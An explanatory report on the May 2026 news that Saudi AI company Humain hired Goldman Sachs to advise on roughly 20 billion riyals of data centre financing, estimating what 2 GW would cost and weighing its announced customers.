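# Humain, Goldman Sachs and the financing of Saudi AI data centres

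## The May 2026 report and the parties to it

On 19 May 2026 Reuters reported that Humain, a Saudi state-controlled artificial intelligence company, had picked the American investment bank Goldman Sachs to advise it on raising money for data centres. Humain wants to fill them with GPUs, the type of processor on which most AI models are trained and run, and rent out the computing power. Federico Maccioni, who wrote the story from Dubai, cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who asked for anonymity because it was not public. They said the investment could require at least 20 billion riyals (about $5.33 billion) in financing and would pay for data centres and chips with 2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, around a third of what Humain aims to have by 2034. One of them placed the sites in the Riyadh area. Humain and Goldman Sachs declined to comment. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi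 sovereign wealth fund that then owned Humain, referred questions to the company.

The appointment and the size of the package are therefore supported only by two anonymous sources, and the location by only one. The dollar figure is a minimum for what "could" be needed, and it may be the cost of the whole investment or only the part that Humain wants to raise from outsiders.

The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Humain's 2 GW would be more than four times that. Few companies can pay for building on this scale from their own cash. Maccioni cited an International Energy Agency estimate that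 the world will invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, which the agency considers more than AI companies can fund from their balance sheets alone.

Maccioni's sources described a mandate, which is a client's appointment of a bank to do a defined job, not a loan. Humain has since signed loans of up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), but that is an eighth of the sum in the May report.

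### Humain and its owners

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced Humain on 12 May 2025, the week of President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia. He is the country's prime minister and chairs both PIF and Humain. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), the company would "operate and invest across the artificial intelligence (AI) value chain", from data centres and cloud computing to AI models and finished products. It would also bring together data centre projects already under way in the kingdom and buy the hardware for them.

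Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*, from August 2025, traces Humain to a merger of existing Saudi businesses, including the Saudi Company for AI, which PIF had set up in 2021, and Aramco Digital, the AI unit of the state oil company Aramco. It is unclear how much of Aramco's AI business moved to Humain in the merger, because Aramco was still handing over "AI, compute, and digital assets" under a deal that closed in November 2026.

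Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco Digital. His biography at the Milken Institute, an American think tank, says he took over at Humain in May 2025, the month it launched (Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin*), while Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage* gives December 2024. Both dates could be right if he began work before the company's public launch.

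The biography divides the business into four layers: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. The upper layers have produced Allam, an Arabic language model; Humain Chat, a chatbot; Horizon, a line of computers; and Humain One, a product for companies. All four appear in Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Humain also holds a minority stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The package in the May report concerns only the infrastructure layer, meaning the data centres and the chips inside them. This layer needs a lot of capital, and it is the one lenders know best how to judge because, like other things they finance, it is a large asset that earns rent.

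PIF was the only owner Maccioni named in May. On 1 November 2026, PIF and Aramco announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of Humain and PIF had kept 51%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). The Saudi state backs both shareholders, and Hancock notes that state capital has paid for most of Humain's growth so far. That might reassure a lender, but even a sovereign owner does not owe its company's debts unless it has signed a guarantee, and Maccioni's sources mentioned none.

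### How much capacity Humain plans to build

Shortly after the launch, Amin gave the Financial Times targets of 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter. Fast Company Middle East later reported the same targets.

Other sources give different figures for 2034. Semafor reported 6 GW after its own interview with Amin in August 2025. *Saudi AI firm Humain unveils 6 gigawatt data centre plan*, a Reuters dispatch by Saba and Ramadan (2025), quotes Amin as saying "approximately 6 gigawatts" at a conference in Riyadh in October 2025, but gives no year for the figure. Hancock gave "over 6 GW" in September 2026. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, by the lawyers Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), gives 6.4 GW for what appears to be the same target. Loose rounding probably explains most of the variation, but the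 gap between 6 and 6.6 GW is larger than Saudi Arabia's total data centre capacity in early 2026.

The 2030 target has changed more. Hancock still gave it as 1.9 GW in September 2026. Two months later, in the press release on the Aramco deal, PIF and Aramco wrote of "3 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030", an increase of 58%. In the release, reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), they neither explained the increase nor gave a new figure for 2034. Aramco was adding its own computing assets, which may account for some of the increase.

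In the May report, Maccioni's sources compared the 2 GW with the 2034 target, and "around a third" holds whether that target is 6 GW (33%) or 6.6 GW (30%). The 2 GW is slightly more than the 2030 target as it then stood, and two thirds of the newer target of 3 GW. Maccioni gave no date for the 2 GW to be running, so a lender could not tell from his story whether the money is for four years of construction or eight.

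Anyone adding up Humain's announcements could easily count the same gigawatts two or three times, because the same round numbers are attached to different projects. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* assigns the 1.9 GW and 6 GW to a joint venture between Humain and the chip maker AMD. This looks like a confusion, or an early plan that was later reduced, because the venture that AMD, Cisco and Humain agreed to form in November 2025 was for up to 1 GW by 2030, as Hundt and colleagues record. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that a contractor won infrastructure work on a single 6 GW Humain campus in September 2026. The award was on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which normally means that the builder joins while the design is still in progress and before the parties have agreed a full price.

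"Capacity" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either IT load or the size of the grid connection. IT load is the electrical power that a data centre's computers draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. If overheads add 30%, a data centre with 2 GW of IT load needs 2.6 GW from the grid, while a 2 GW grid connection leaves only about 1.5 GW for computers. Maccioni's sources did not specify which they meant, and Humain's targets are equally vague.

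Infra's two loans were announced together with very different capacity figures, and a headline could accurately use either one. One loan pays for GPUs with about 25 MW of IT load. The other pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW of IT load in future, forty times as much, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

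EnterpriseAM reported that Amin planned to put 18,000 Nvidia chips in his first data centre, a 50 MW site. That is about 2.8 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. At that ratio, 2 GW would support roughly 720,000 chips. The real number may well be lower, since newer chips tend to draw more power.

### Debt, equity and the point at which money moves

A company can pay for a data centre with debt, which it must repay with interest on agreed dates, or with equity, which is money from owners. Owners are paid only after lenders, so they bear losses first. A data centre might cost 100 million riyals, with lenders supplying 70 million and owners 30 million. If it later sells for 80 million, the lenders get all their money back and the owners get 10 million. If it sells for 60 million, the owners lose everything and the lenders lose 10 million. Lenders therefore want more equity in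 the project, while owners would rather put in less of their own money and keep whatever the project earns above its interest bill. A financing package is the combination of loans, equity and other funding that the two sides agree on.

In an ordinary corporate loan, Humain itself would borrow, and the lenders could claim against everything it owns. In project finance, a separate company that owns a particular data centre or group of them takes the loan and repays it mainly from that project's income. The lenders take security over the project's assets, so they can seize them if the company stops paying. If the project fails, they usually have little or no claim on the parent. This protects Humain and its shareholders, so lenders examine the project much more closely.

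Above all, lenders want to know who will pay the rent. A new project company has no record of earnings, so its best evidence is a customer contract, a binding promise to rent data centre space or computing power for a set term. Financiers call this offtake. A bank can lend against ten years of fixed payments from a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google), but not against a statement that the hyperscaler is "exploring a partnership", which nobody can enforce.

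There is a similar difference with loans. Parties often begin with a framework agreement, which sets out the terms they intend but may not oblige either side to lend or borrow. They sign loan contracts later, and these release money only once certain conditions are met. For a data centre, the conditions might include a power connection, export licences for the chips and proof that the owners have paid in their equity. Financial close is the point at which the parties have signed the contracts and met the conditions, so the borrower can draw the money. Humain and Infra, both arms of the same state, signed a non-binding framework for up to 4.5 billion riyals at Davos in January 2026, and loan agreements for up to 2.5 billion riyals on 8 November, according to Nexithon Technologies. They took about ten months to turn a little over half of the framework amount into contracts.

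### What a bank can be hired to do

Maccioni wrote that Humain had picked Goldman Sachs to "advise". A day later, *Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain's data centers* (Ismail, 2026) described the bank as an adviser appointed "to arrange" the package. Ismail's only stated source was the Reuters story, so the change of verb is not evidence of a larger role. Advising and arranging are different jobs in banking, and neither commits the bank to providing money.

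An adviser works for the borrower. On a project like Humain's, it would build a financial model, a spreadsheet that projects costs, income and debt payments year by year, and use it to test how much debt the project can carry. It would also recommend which lenders and investors to approach, prepare the documents they need and help negotiate the terms. It does not put in its own money. Advisers usually earn a retainer during the work and a much larger success fee at financial close, often a percentage of the sum raised. For example, a fee of half a percent on 20 billion riyals would be 100 million riyals, or about $27 million. Maccioni did not report a fee for Goldman.

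An arranger assembles a group of banks, called a syndicate, to make the loan. It gets them to agree on common terms and sign the contracts, for a fee that is again a percentage of the loan. It commonly lends a share itself. If it has agreed only to use its best efforts, the borrower bears the risk that too few banks will join. For example, if Humain sought 20 billion riyals and the syndicate offered 12 billion, Humain would get only 12 billion.

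An underwriter takes on that risk by committing to the full sum in advance. In the same example, it would have to provide the missing 8 billion itself. It charges more for this, and its contract often lets it raise the interest rate or tighten the terms if other banks are reluctant to lend. Bond underwriters typically buy the whole issue from the borrower and resell it to investors at a slightly higher price.

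The lender hands over the money and may wait many years to get it back. It earns interest, typically a market benchmark rate plus a margin, as well as an upfront fee and a smaller charge on money it has promised but the borrower has not yet drawn. On a 20 billion riyal loan, an extra half a percentage point of margin costs the borrower 100 million riyals a year. If an adviser negotiated that half point away, the saving would cover the illustrative fee above within a year, and such savings are the main reason to pay for an adviser.

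The way a bank is paid biases its advice. An adviser on a success fee earns little by telling its client to wait a year, build half as much or drop the project, even when that is the right advice. An underwriter wants terms generous enough to investors that the debt sells quickly, and the borrower pays for those terms. The conflict of interest grows when one bank takes several roles. A bank that advises Humain and also lends to it would be negotiating partly against itself, and one that hopes to sell bonds later has a reason to recommend bonds now. Clients can forbid their adviser to lend, or hire a second adviser to check the terms. Banks keep the teams apart and disclose the overlap. Some borrowers knowingly accept the conflict, because other lenders have a reason to take a deal seriously when a bank risks its own money on it.

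Goldman's ties to Humain's majority owner go beyond this mandate. PIF has signed a memorandum of understanding with Goldman Sachs Asset Management, which invests clients' money, as Nair notes in *Aramco to acquire minority stake in PIF-owned HUMAIN*. If a fund run by the asset management arm bought Humain's debt, one part of Goldman would be trying to keep Humain's borrowing costs low while another sought a good return on that debt. There is no public sign that this has happened, but other lenders would have good reason to ask about it before relying on Goldman's figures.

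## Working out what 2 gigawatts would cost

Spread over 2 GW, 20 billion riyals comes to 10 million riyals ($2.7 million) per megawatt. When Reuters published its story, Humain had already agreed to pay almost four times that much per megawatt for a building without chips, so the reported sum cannot be the full cost of 2 GW. Humain's contracts and loans give a rough idea of how much more 2 GW would cost.

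The usual way to estimate the cost is to split a data centre into layers, find a price per megawatt of IT load for each, and multiply by the planned capacity. The bottom layer is the land and the substations and power lines that connect it to the grid. Next comes the building, where transformers, backup power and cooling equipment usually cost far more than the walls and roof. The top layer is the chips, the servers that hold them and the network that links them. The method assumes that cost rises in proportion to size, which is only roughly true because buyers get discounts on large orders, but a builder who needs thousands of transformers at once may have to pay more for them.

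### Land and the grid connection

Infra's loan for 1 GW of grid connections is capped at 1.4 billion riyals, according to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026). At that rate, grid connections would cost 1.4 million riyals per megawatt, or 2.8 billion for 2 GW. The true cost could be higher, because the cap only limits what Infra will lend, and Humain may be paying for part of the work itself. The loan does not cover power stations.

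Humain has published no price for its land. Design work adds a little more. Nexithon Technologies reports that Edarat has a $52.7 million contract to design and supervise 200 MW of Humain's capacity, or about 1 million riyals per megawatt. Even if all of this cost twice Infra's ceiling, the total for 2 GW would be under 6 billion riyals, which is small compared with the other two layers.

### The building

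The best evidence on building costs comes from Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology company that is building data centres for Humain. MIS trades on the Saudi stock exchange and has to disclose large contracts, but it gives their value as a percentage of its annual revenue. Journalists calculated the riyal figures in the press from those percentages, and each figure is a minimum.

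Humain awarded MIS its first data centre in December 2025. The contract was worth more than 155% of MIS's 2024 revenue, including value-added tax, which Argaam's *MIS wins project with HUMAIN worth over 155% of 2024 revenues* (2025) calculates as about 1.88 billion riyals. The two companies signed the 50 MW contract on 4 March 2026, according to Ismail's *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (2026).

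In August 2026 Humain expanded the project to 250 MW, and El Chmouri and Sazonov (2026), in *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*, put the contract at more than 8.76 billion riyals. (Nexithon Technologies gives 8.77 billion.) This total covers all 250 MW and includes the original 1.88 billion. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW*, MIS told the stock exchange that the total value after the increase exceeded 689% of the company's 2025 revenue. That revenue was 1.272 billion riyals, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Al Moammar expands its projects with Humain* (2026, in Arabic), and 689% of it is 8.76 billion. The price is therefore about 35 million riyals per megawatt, rather than the 44 million that comes from dividing the total by only the added 200 MW.

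Only the first 50 MW looks firm. The August document was a letter of award, with a contract to follow. In October MIS received its first work order, which covered 50 MW and was worth more than 148% of its 2025 revenue, again about 1.88 billion riyals. MIS expected further orders for later expansions, according to Akhbaar24's *MIS receives first work order from Humain* (2026, in Arabic). The price of the other 200 MW could still change, and Humain could order less.

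The contractor is also small relative to the job. The expanded contract is worth almost seven times MIS's annual revenue and nearly as much as the whole company, which El Chmouri and Sazonov valued at 9.75 billion riyals. A 20% overrun would add about 1.75 billion riyals to the cost, more than MIS's revenue for all of 2025. A fixed price offers limited protection if the builder cannot afford to honour it, so a careful lender would expect Humain to hold a reserve on top of the contract sum.

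MIS has a separate award from Humain for hosting services, which Al-Eqtisadiah puts at more than 381.6 million riyals. The award covers housing Humain's equipment in a data centre, so it does not belong in an estimate of building costs.

Humain's tender for a 100 MW data centre at Al Sa'ad, its large site east of Riyadh, points to a similar price. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion, or 3.75 billion riyals. One contractor would design the facility, buy the equipment and build it. Humain can expand the facility to 200 MW, but the estimate is probably for 100 MW. If it included the expansion, the price would be about 19 million riyals per megawatt, far below any comparable Saudi contract. Humain had not yet awarded the contract when MEED, a trade publication, made the estimate, so the bids may differ from it.

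A smaller project in Riyadh costs more per megawatt. Humain and Center3, the data centre arm of the Saudi telecoms group STC, are building a 50 MW facility there. The contract for its first 16.2 MW of IT load is worth an estimated 750 million riyals, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). This includes infrastructure works, some of which may also serve the second phase.

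Two projects for other Saudi owners show that Humain is not paying unusual prices. Zawya reports that MIS is adding 72 MW to the data centres of an investment fund, Saudi Data Centres Fund 1, for about 3 billion riyals. MIS is also adding 64 MW for Saudi Fransi Capital, an investment firm, for 1.95 billion to 2.5 billion riyals, according to EnterpriseAM's *Al Moammar snags Humain data center contract*.

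The lowest estimate is for the largest project, the 6 GW campus at Al Sa'ad. MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026) puts the entire campus at about $48 billion (180 billion riyals). The works it lists include earthworks, roads, power and telecoms systems, but no chips. This is a planning figure from before most of the contracts existed, and early budgets for large projects tend to rise.

| Project | Value (riyals) | Capacity | Per MW (riyals) | Same rate for 2 GW (riyals) |
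|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, original MIS contract | 1.88 billion | 50 MW | 37.6 million | 75 billion |
| Humain, expanded MIS contract | 8.76 billion | 250 MW | 35.1 million | 70 billion |
| Humain, Al Sa'ad tender | 3.75 billion | 100 MW | 37.5 million | 75 billion |
| Humain and Center3, first phase | 750 million | 16.2 MW | 46.3 million | 93 billion |
| Saudi Data Centres Fund 1 | 3 billion | 72 MW | 41.7 million | 83 billion |
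| Saudi Fransi Capital | 1.95–2.5 billion | 64 MW | 30.5–39.1 million | 61–78 billion |
| Al Sa'ad campus, whole plan | 180 billion | 6 GW | 30 million | 60 billion |

MIS is the contractor in four of the seven rows, so their similar prices partly reflect one company's pricing. The rows are also harder to compare because the original MIS contract includes Saudi Arabia's 15% value-added tax, without which its price falls to about 33 million riyals per megawatt. Some of the capacities may refer to the grid connection rather than IT load. None of this changes the estimate much. The Al Sa'ad rate of 37.5 million riyals per megawatt is near the middle of the range and comes from the site where Humain plans to build the most. At that rate, the buildings for 2 GW would cost 75 billion riyals.

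### The chips

Humain has not published what it pays for chips. The closest available figure is Infra's GPU loan of up to 1.1 billion riyals for about 25 MW. That is 44 million riyals per megawatt, or 88 billion riyals for 2 GW. Nexithon Technologies makes the same division and calls the result "a guide rather than a price".

In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of new capacity with about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, 25 MW holds about 8,000 GPUs, and Infra's ceiling allows roughly $36,500 for each. 2 GW could hold about 640,000. If Humain spent all 20 billion riyals on those GPUs and nothing on buildings, it would have about $8,300 for each.

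The chips probably cost more than the loan, because lenders usually want the owner to put in some equity. If Infra were lending three quarters of the price, the chips would cost about 59 million riyals per megawatt, or 117 billion for 2 GW. The real cost could also be lower than an estimate based on the loan, since Humain may not need the full amount and "about 25 MW" is rounded.

Figures from the chip industry are much higher. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that price, the chips alone would cost about 131 million riyals per megawatt, three times Infra's ceiling. Huang had an interest in describing a large market for his products, and he was talking about Nvidia's newest and most expensive systems. But Humain plans to buy new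 Nvidia systems too, so 88 billion riyals for the chips in 2 GW is probably a low estimate.

### Adding the layers together

The buildings would cost 75 billion riyals and the chips 88 billion, a total of 163 billion riyals, or about $43 billion. The reported 20 billion riyals is about 12% of that. Adding the grid connection raises the total to 166 billion riyals, and the share still rounds to 12%.

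The gap remains under any reasonable change to the inputs. With the lowest building cost in the table, the total is 148 billion riyals. If the 2 GW refers to the grid connection and overheads add 40%, the IT load is only about 1.4 GW and the total falls to roughly 116 billion; 20 billion would be 17% of that. Huang's figures imply a higher total of 375 billion to 450 billion riyals for 2 GW, of which 20 billion would be about 5%.

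These totals leave out interest during construction, when the project has no income. Suppose Humain borrowed three quarters of the 163 billion riyals at 6%, drew it evenly over two years of construction and added the interest to the debt. The interest would come to more than 7 billion riyals, over a third of the sum in the May report.

Amin's own estimate is lower. In 2025 he put the cost of 6.6 GW at around $77 billion "at current market rates", according to EnterpriseAM. That is about 44 million riyals per megawatt, or 88 billion riyals for 2 GW. His figure is slightly above the cost of buildings and grid connection in the Saudi contracts, and about half the cost of buildings and chips together. Amin may have left out most of the chips, perhaps because he expected customers to bring them, or been too optimistic. Even at his figure, 20 billion riyals would cover less than a quarter of 2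 GW.

As a rough outside check, the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that expanding AI and cloud computing in Saudi Arabia could need up to $42 billion of project capital by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if developers deliver about half of the capacity they have announced (MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*). Humain's 2 GW alone would cost slightly more than that on the estimate above. The same article reports a forecast that the country's data centre capacity will grow from 410 MW to 1 GW by 2030. Dividing $42 billion by that growth gives $71 million per megawatt, which is higher even than Huang's figure, so the two forecasts probably assume different amounts of building. The consultancy's split between debt and equity, roughly three to one, is more useful. At that ratio, Humain would need to borrow about 124 billion riyals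 for 2 GW, six times the reported package.

### Why the reported sum might be so low

Humain knew these prices in May. It had signed the original MIS contract, at 37.6 million riyals per megawatt, eleven weeks before the Reuters story. Humain and Goldman are unlikely to have thought that 20 billion riyals would build and equip 2 GW, so the figure probably covers something narrower.

The reported 20 billion riyals may cover only a first phase. MEED Projects describes the first phase of Al Sa'ad as two plots of 1 GW each, out of six, so the 2 GW could be that phase. That would fit the Riyadh location given by one of Maccioni's sources. But the sum would be too small, because a third of MEED Projects' budget for the campus is about 60 billion riyals, three times the reported package, before any chips. Middle East AI News (2026) reports that Humain expects the first phase to deliver 1 GW in 2027.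 If the package covers only that 1 GW, it comes to 20 million riyals per megawatt, still only a little over half the price of a building.

The 20 billion riyals makes more sense as the budget for a much smaller first step. At 37.5 million riyals per megawatt for the building and 44 million for the chips, it would pay for about 245 MW, ready to use. That is very close to the 250 MW that Humain has since awarded to MIS, where the building contract and chips at Infra's rate would cost 19.8 billion. The match may be a coincidence, since the chip price is so uncertain and MIS announced the expansion three months after the Reuters story. But 250 MW was already a figure in Humain's plans, as its January framework with Infra was for the same capacity, according to Arab News.

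Alternatively, the package may pay for only one layer, with Humain raising the rest elsewhere. Infra's two loans already split the financing by layer. According to Middle East AI News, citing Bloomberg, Humain also plans a fund that would start with $2.5 billion (9.4 billion riyals) of debt and equity for the 250 MW that MIS is building. That is only 7% more than the building contract, so the fund appears to be sized for the buildings and not the chips. But 20 billion riyals does not match the cost of any complete layer of a 2 GW project. It is about seven times the cost of the grid connection and around a quarter of the cost of either the buildings or the chips.

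The financing could still cover only part of the cost of one layer, with other lenders and shareholders providing the rest. The January framework between Humain and Infra is a precedent. It set a ceiling of 4.5 billion riyals for 250 MW, or 18 million riyals per megawatt. That is about half of what a building costs per megawatt, so the money could pay for only part of the stated capacity.

If customers brought their own chips, Humain would supply space, power and cooling, and its bill for 2 GW would fall by more than half, to about 78 billion riyals. Nebius may be one such customer, since AI cloud companies like it normally install their own chips. It has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW at a campus that Humain and the developer DataVolt plan on the Red Sea coast, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. But 20 billion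 riyals is only about a quarter of 78 billion, and Maccioni's sources said the money was for chips as well as data centres, so customers' chips could explain only part of the gap.

Finally, the figure may be a loose minimum. "At least" 20 billion riyals would be true even if the project needed 160 billion, and people who discuss a deal before its terms are set often give a round number they are sure it will exceed. This explanation is hard to rule out, but it would make the figure almost useless as a guide to how much Humain has to borrow.

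The explanation that fits the evidence best is that 20 billion riyals is a minimum figure for a small first step. Humain buys in small pieces: a work order for 50 MW, a tender for 100 MW, a loan for 25 MW of chips. The normal way to finance a project of this size would be to raise the 20 billion riyals for the first few hundred megawatts and go back to lenders once those have customers. If so, 2 GW is the capacity Humain hopes to reach through several rounds of borrowing.

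The table of sources and uses that lenders to a large project receive would settle most of this, because it lists where the money comes from and what it will pay for. If the uses covered about 250 MW of buildings and chips, the package would be for a first phase. If they covered buildings for a larger capacity but no chips, Humain's customer contracts would show whether it or its tenants were buying the chips. A long list of other lenders and shareholders among the sources would mean that the 20 billion was only part of the total. Humain has not published such a table, but the loan contracts could show some of the same facts. A lender that takes security over GPUs has probably helped to pay for them, and the conditions for drawing the money usually state how many megawatts the borrower must build.

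## Signing customers whose payments can repay the debt

Even a first phase of 250 MW would commit Humain to fixed debt payments of about 2.7 billion riyals ($715 million) a year, on top of electricity and staff costs, if it borrowed three quarters of the cost at 6%. This assumes it repaid the loan for the buildings over 15 years and the loan for the chips over five, because chips lose their value sooner. At the Saudi prices above, annual payments per megawatt would be about 2.9 million riyals for the buildings and 7.8 million for the chips.

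All of this money has to come from customers. Without them, the lenders' security would be an empty data centre and chips that lose value every month.

### What makes a contract good enough to lend against

The value of a ten-year promise to pay depends on the company that makes it. Lenders would treat a long contract with Amazon almost like an Amazon bond, but a loss-making start-up can sign the same contract and fail within three years. Lenders may still accept a weak customer if a stronger parent guarantees its payments or if it pays part of the price in advance. QumulusAI, a small American computing provider, obtained $21.9 million in upfront commitments, about 18% of its contracts' total value, according to BTW Media's *QumulusAI signs $124m deals for 1,280 Blackwell GPUs*.

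The length of the contract matters because repaying a loan that outlasts it depends on finding another customer. Lenders count only the years in which the customer cannot leave. If a customer can end a ten-year contract after three years, lenders will treat it as a three-year contract, unless the customer must pay off the remaining debt when it leaves.

Lenders also want take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. If a customer pays only for what it uses and uses 60% of the capacity, income falls by 40% while the debt payments stay the same.

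Customers normally start paying when the capacity is ready. If it is late, Humain may owe them a penalty for each day of delay, and after a final deadline they can usually cancel. Humain can therefore lose a good contract because the chips or the grid connection arrived a year late. It could try to pass the penalties on to its builder, but a builder the size of MIS could not pay large ones for long.

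### Renting out a building or selling computing power

Humain can rent out a building with power and cooling and let the customer install its own chips. These leases commonly run for ten to fifteen years, and the tenant usually pays for the electricity. Moving out is expensive for a tenant that has installed tens of millions of riyals of equipment per megawatt. Humain can also buy the chips itself and sell computing power. Selling computing power brings in several times as much revenue per megawatt, but the contracts are shorter, often five years or less, and Humain takes the loss if newer chips make its own less valuable.

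In the example above, a landlord would need 2.9 million riyals per megawatt a year to pay its lenders, and a seller of computing power would need 10.7 million. If the computing customer left after three years, Humain would still owe about 14 million riyals per megawatt on the chips, a third of what they cost. The three-year-old chips might sell for less than that debt.

In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, Kahn (2025) thought Humain might have its biggest impact as a landlord to hyperscalers and AI companies. Several of its later agreements are for computing power instead, and the package in the May report was to pay for chips as well as buildings. Lenders would therefore have to judge Humain mainly as a seller of computing power, which is a harder standard to meet than a landlord's.

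### The customers Humain has announced

**xAI.** In November 2025 HUMAIN (2025) announced a "framework agreement" with xAI to develop data centres together in Saudi Arabia, starting with one of at least 500 MW. The announcement gave no site, opening date, price or contract length, and did not specify whether xAI would be a tenant, a co-owner or both. According to Kahn, Huang spoke of Humain "hosting" xAI, which suggests that xAI would be a tenant.

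Elon Musk said the first phase would be only 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). This is probably the 50 MW site that Amin had planned since the launch, because HUMAIN named xAI as its partner in a first cluster of about 18,000 Nvidia chips, the same number Amin had given for that site.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had revenue of $18.67 billion and an operating loss of $2.58 billion in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. A lender would probably want SpaceX itself to guarantee the payments. It would also ask whether xAI still needs the space. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists Anthropic, a rival AI company, as the user of Colossus 1, xAI's 340 MW data centre in Memphis. A company that can spare 340 MW at home is not obviously short of capacity. On the other hand, SpaceX put $7.72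 billion into AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so it may be renting out older chips while it looks for room for new ones.

**Amazon Web Services (AWS).** Amazon's cloud business would be the most creditworthy customer on the list, but it may not be a customer at all. In Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), the two companies announced "plans to provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI accelerators" at a site in Riyadh. At the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU of Humain's October plan, 150,000 chips would draw about 465 MW, though some would be Amazon's own Trainium chips, which may draw a different amount. Amazon gave no start date and did not commit to renting anything. Humain is also joining a programme to resell AWS services, so some money would flow from Humain to Amazon.

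**Together AI**, a San Francisco company that runs open-source AI models for other businesses, announced a partnership with Humain on 31 August 2026. It includes a new 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia, though the companies did not name a city. Together AI is to get 120,000 chips, with 7,000 arriving by November 2026 and the full allocation in 2027, according to Techstrong.it. But at 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 250 MW would power only about 81,000 of the 120,000 chips.

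The companies expect the partnership to yield "over $5 billion in gross annualized revenue in its first year". This is the amount Together AI's customers would pay before the partners divide the money. Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad*, summarising a New York Times story, attributes the forecast of about $5 billion a year to Together AI. Techstrong.it reports that Together AI will use Humain's chips and give Humain "a portion of the resulting revenue". Neither company has published the size of that portion.

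To reach $5 billion, each of the 120,000 chips would have to earn about $4.76 every hour of the year. Techstrong.it also reports that the deal will roughly triple Together AI's capacity, so the company must find customers for new computing power equal to about twice what it has now. If Humain's share were 40%, it would receive $2 billion a year at the forecast sales, well above the $715 million of debt payments in the example. If sales reached only a quarter of the forecast, Humain would receive $500 million and could not pay its lenders in full.

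A revenue share therefore makes Humain's lenders depend on Together AI's sales, unless the contract also sets a minimum payment. Together AI does make agreements with a stated price. Three weeks earlier, IBM had announced a multi-year, $240 million agreement with it for a cluster of Nvidia chips on IBM's cloud (IBM, 2026). Together AI also has Saudi funding. In July 2026, the investment arm of Aramco, which bought 49% of Humain four months later, led Together AI's $800 million funding round (Stanciuc, 2026).

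The strongest claim of a signed contract involves Luma AI, an American video-generation start-up. Amin said Luma had contracted to buy all 100 MW of the first data centre planned by Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco, according to Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). EnterpriseAM reported that Humain had just led a $900 million funding round that valued Luma at $4 billion. In the example, debt payments on 100 MW of buildings and chips would be about $285 million a year, so the entire round would cover them for a little over three years if Luma spent the money on nothing else.

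The project has also changed. AMD (2025) expected the venture to start operating in 2026, with a first phase of 100 MW using its MI450 chips. In August 2026 AMD (2026) announced that Humain was serving customers on an older model, the MI355X, but did not give the capacity. The venture's next phase had become "up to 250 MW", with the first part due in the second half of 2027. AMD did not mention Luma. If Luma's contract has a deadline, the delay may have given Luma the right to cancel.

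EnterpriseAM also reports that Luma will be the first large customer of Project Halo, a group of Saudi data centres planned to reach 2 GW. The May report gives the same capacity, but this may be a coincidence, and Luma's known commitment is for a twentieth of that capacity.

Nebius reached a preliminary agreement in October 2026 for up to half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon, the Red Sea campus, Telecompaper reports. That capacity should be available in 2028, according to w.media's *DataVolt and HUMAIN break ground on first AI data center in NEOM*. Oxagon is across the country from Riyadh, so Nebius's payments can help repay a loan for the Riyadh data centres only if Humain puts both sites in the same financing.

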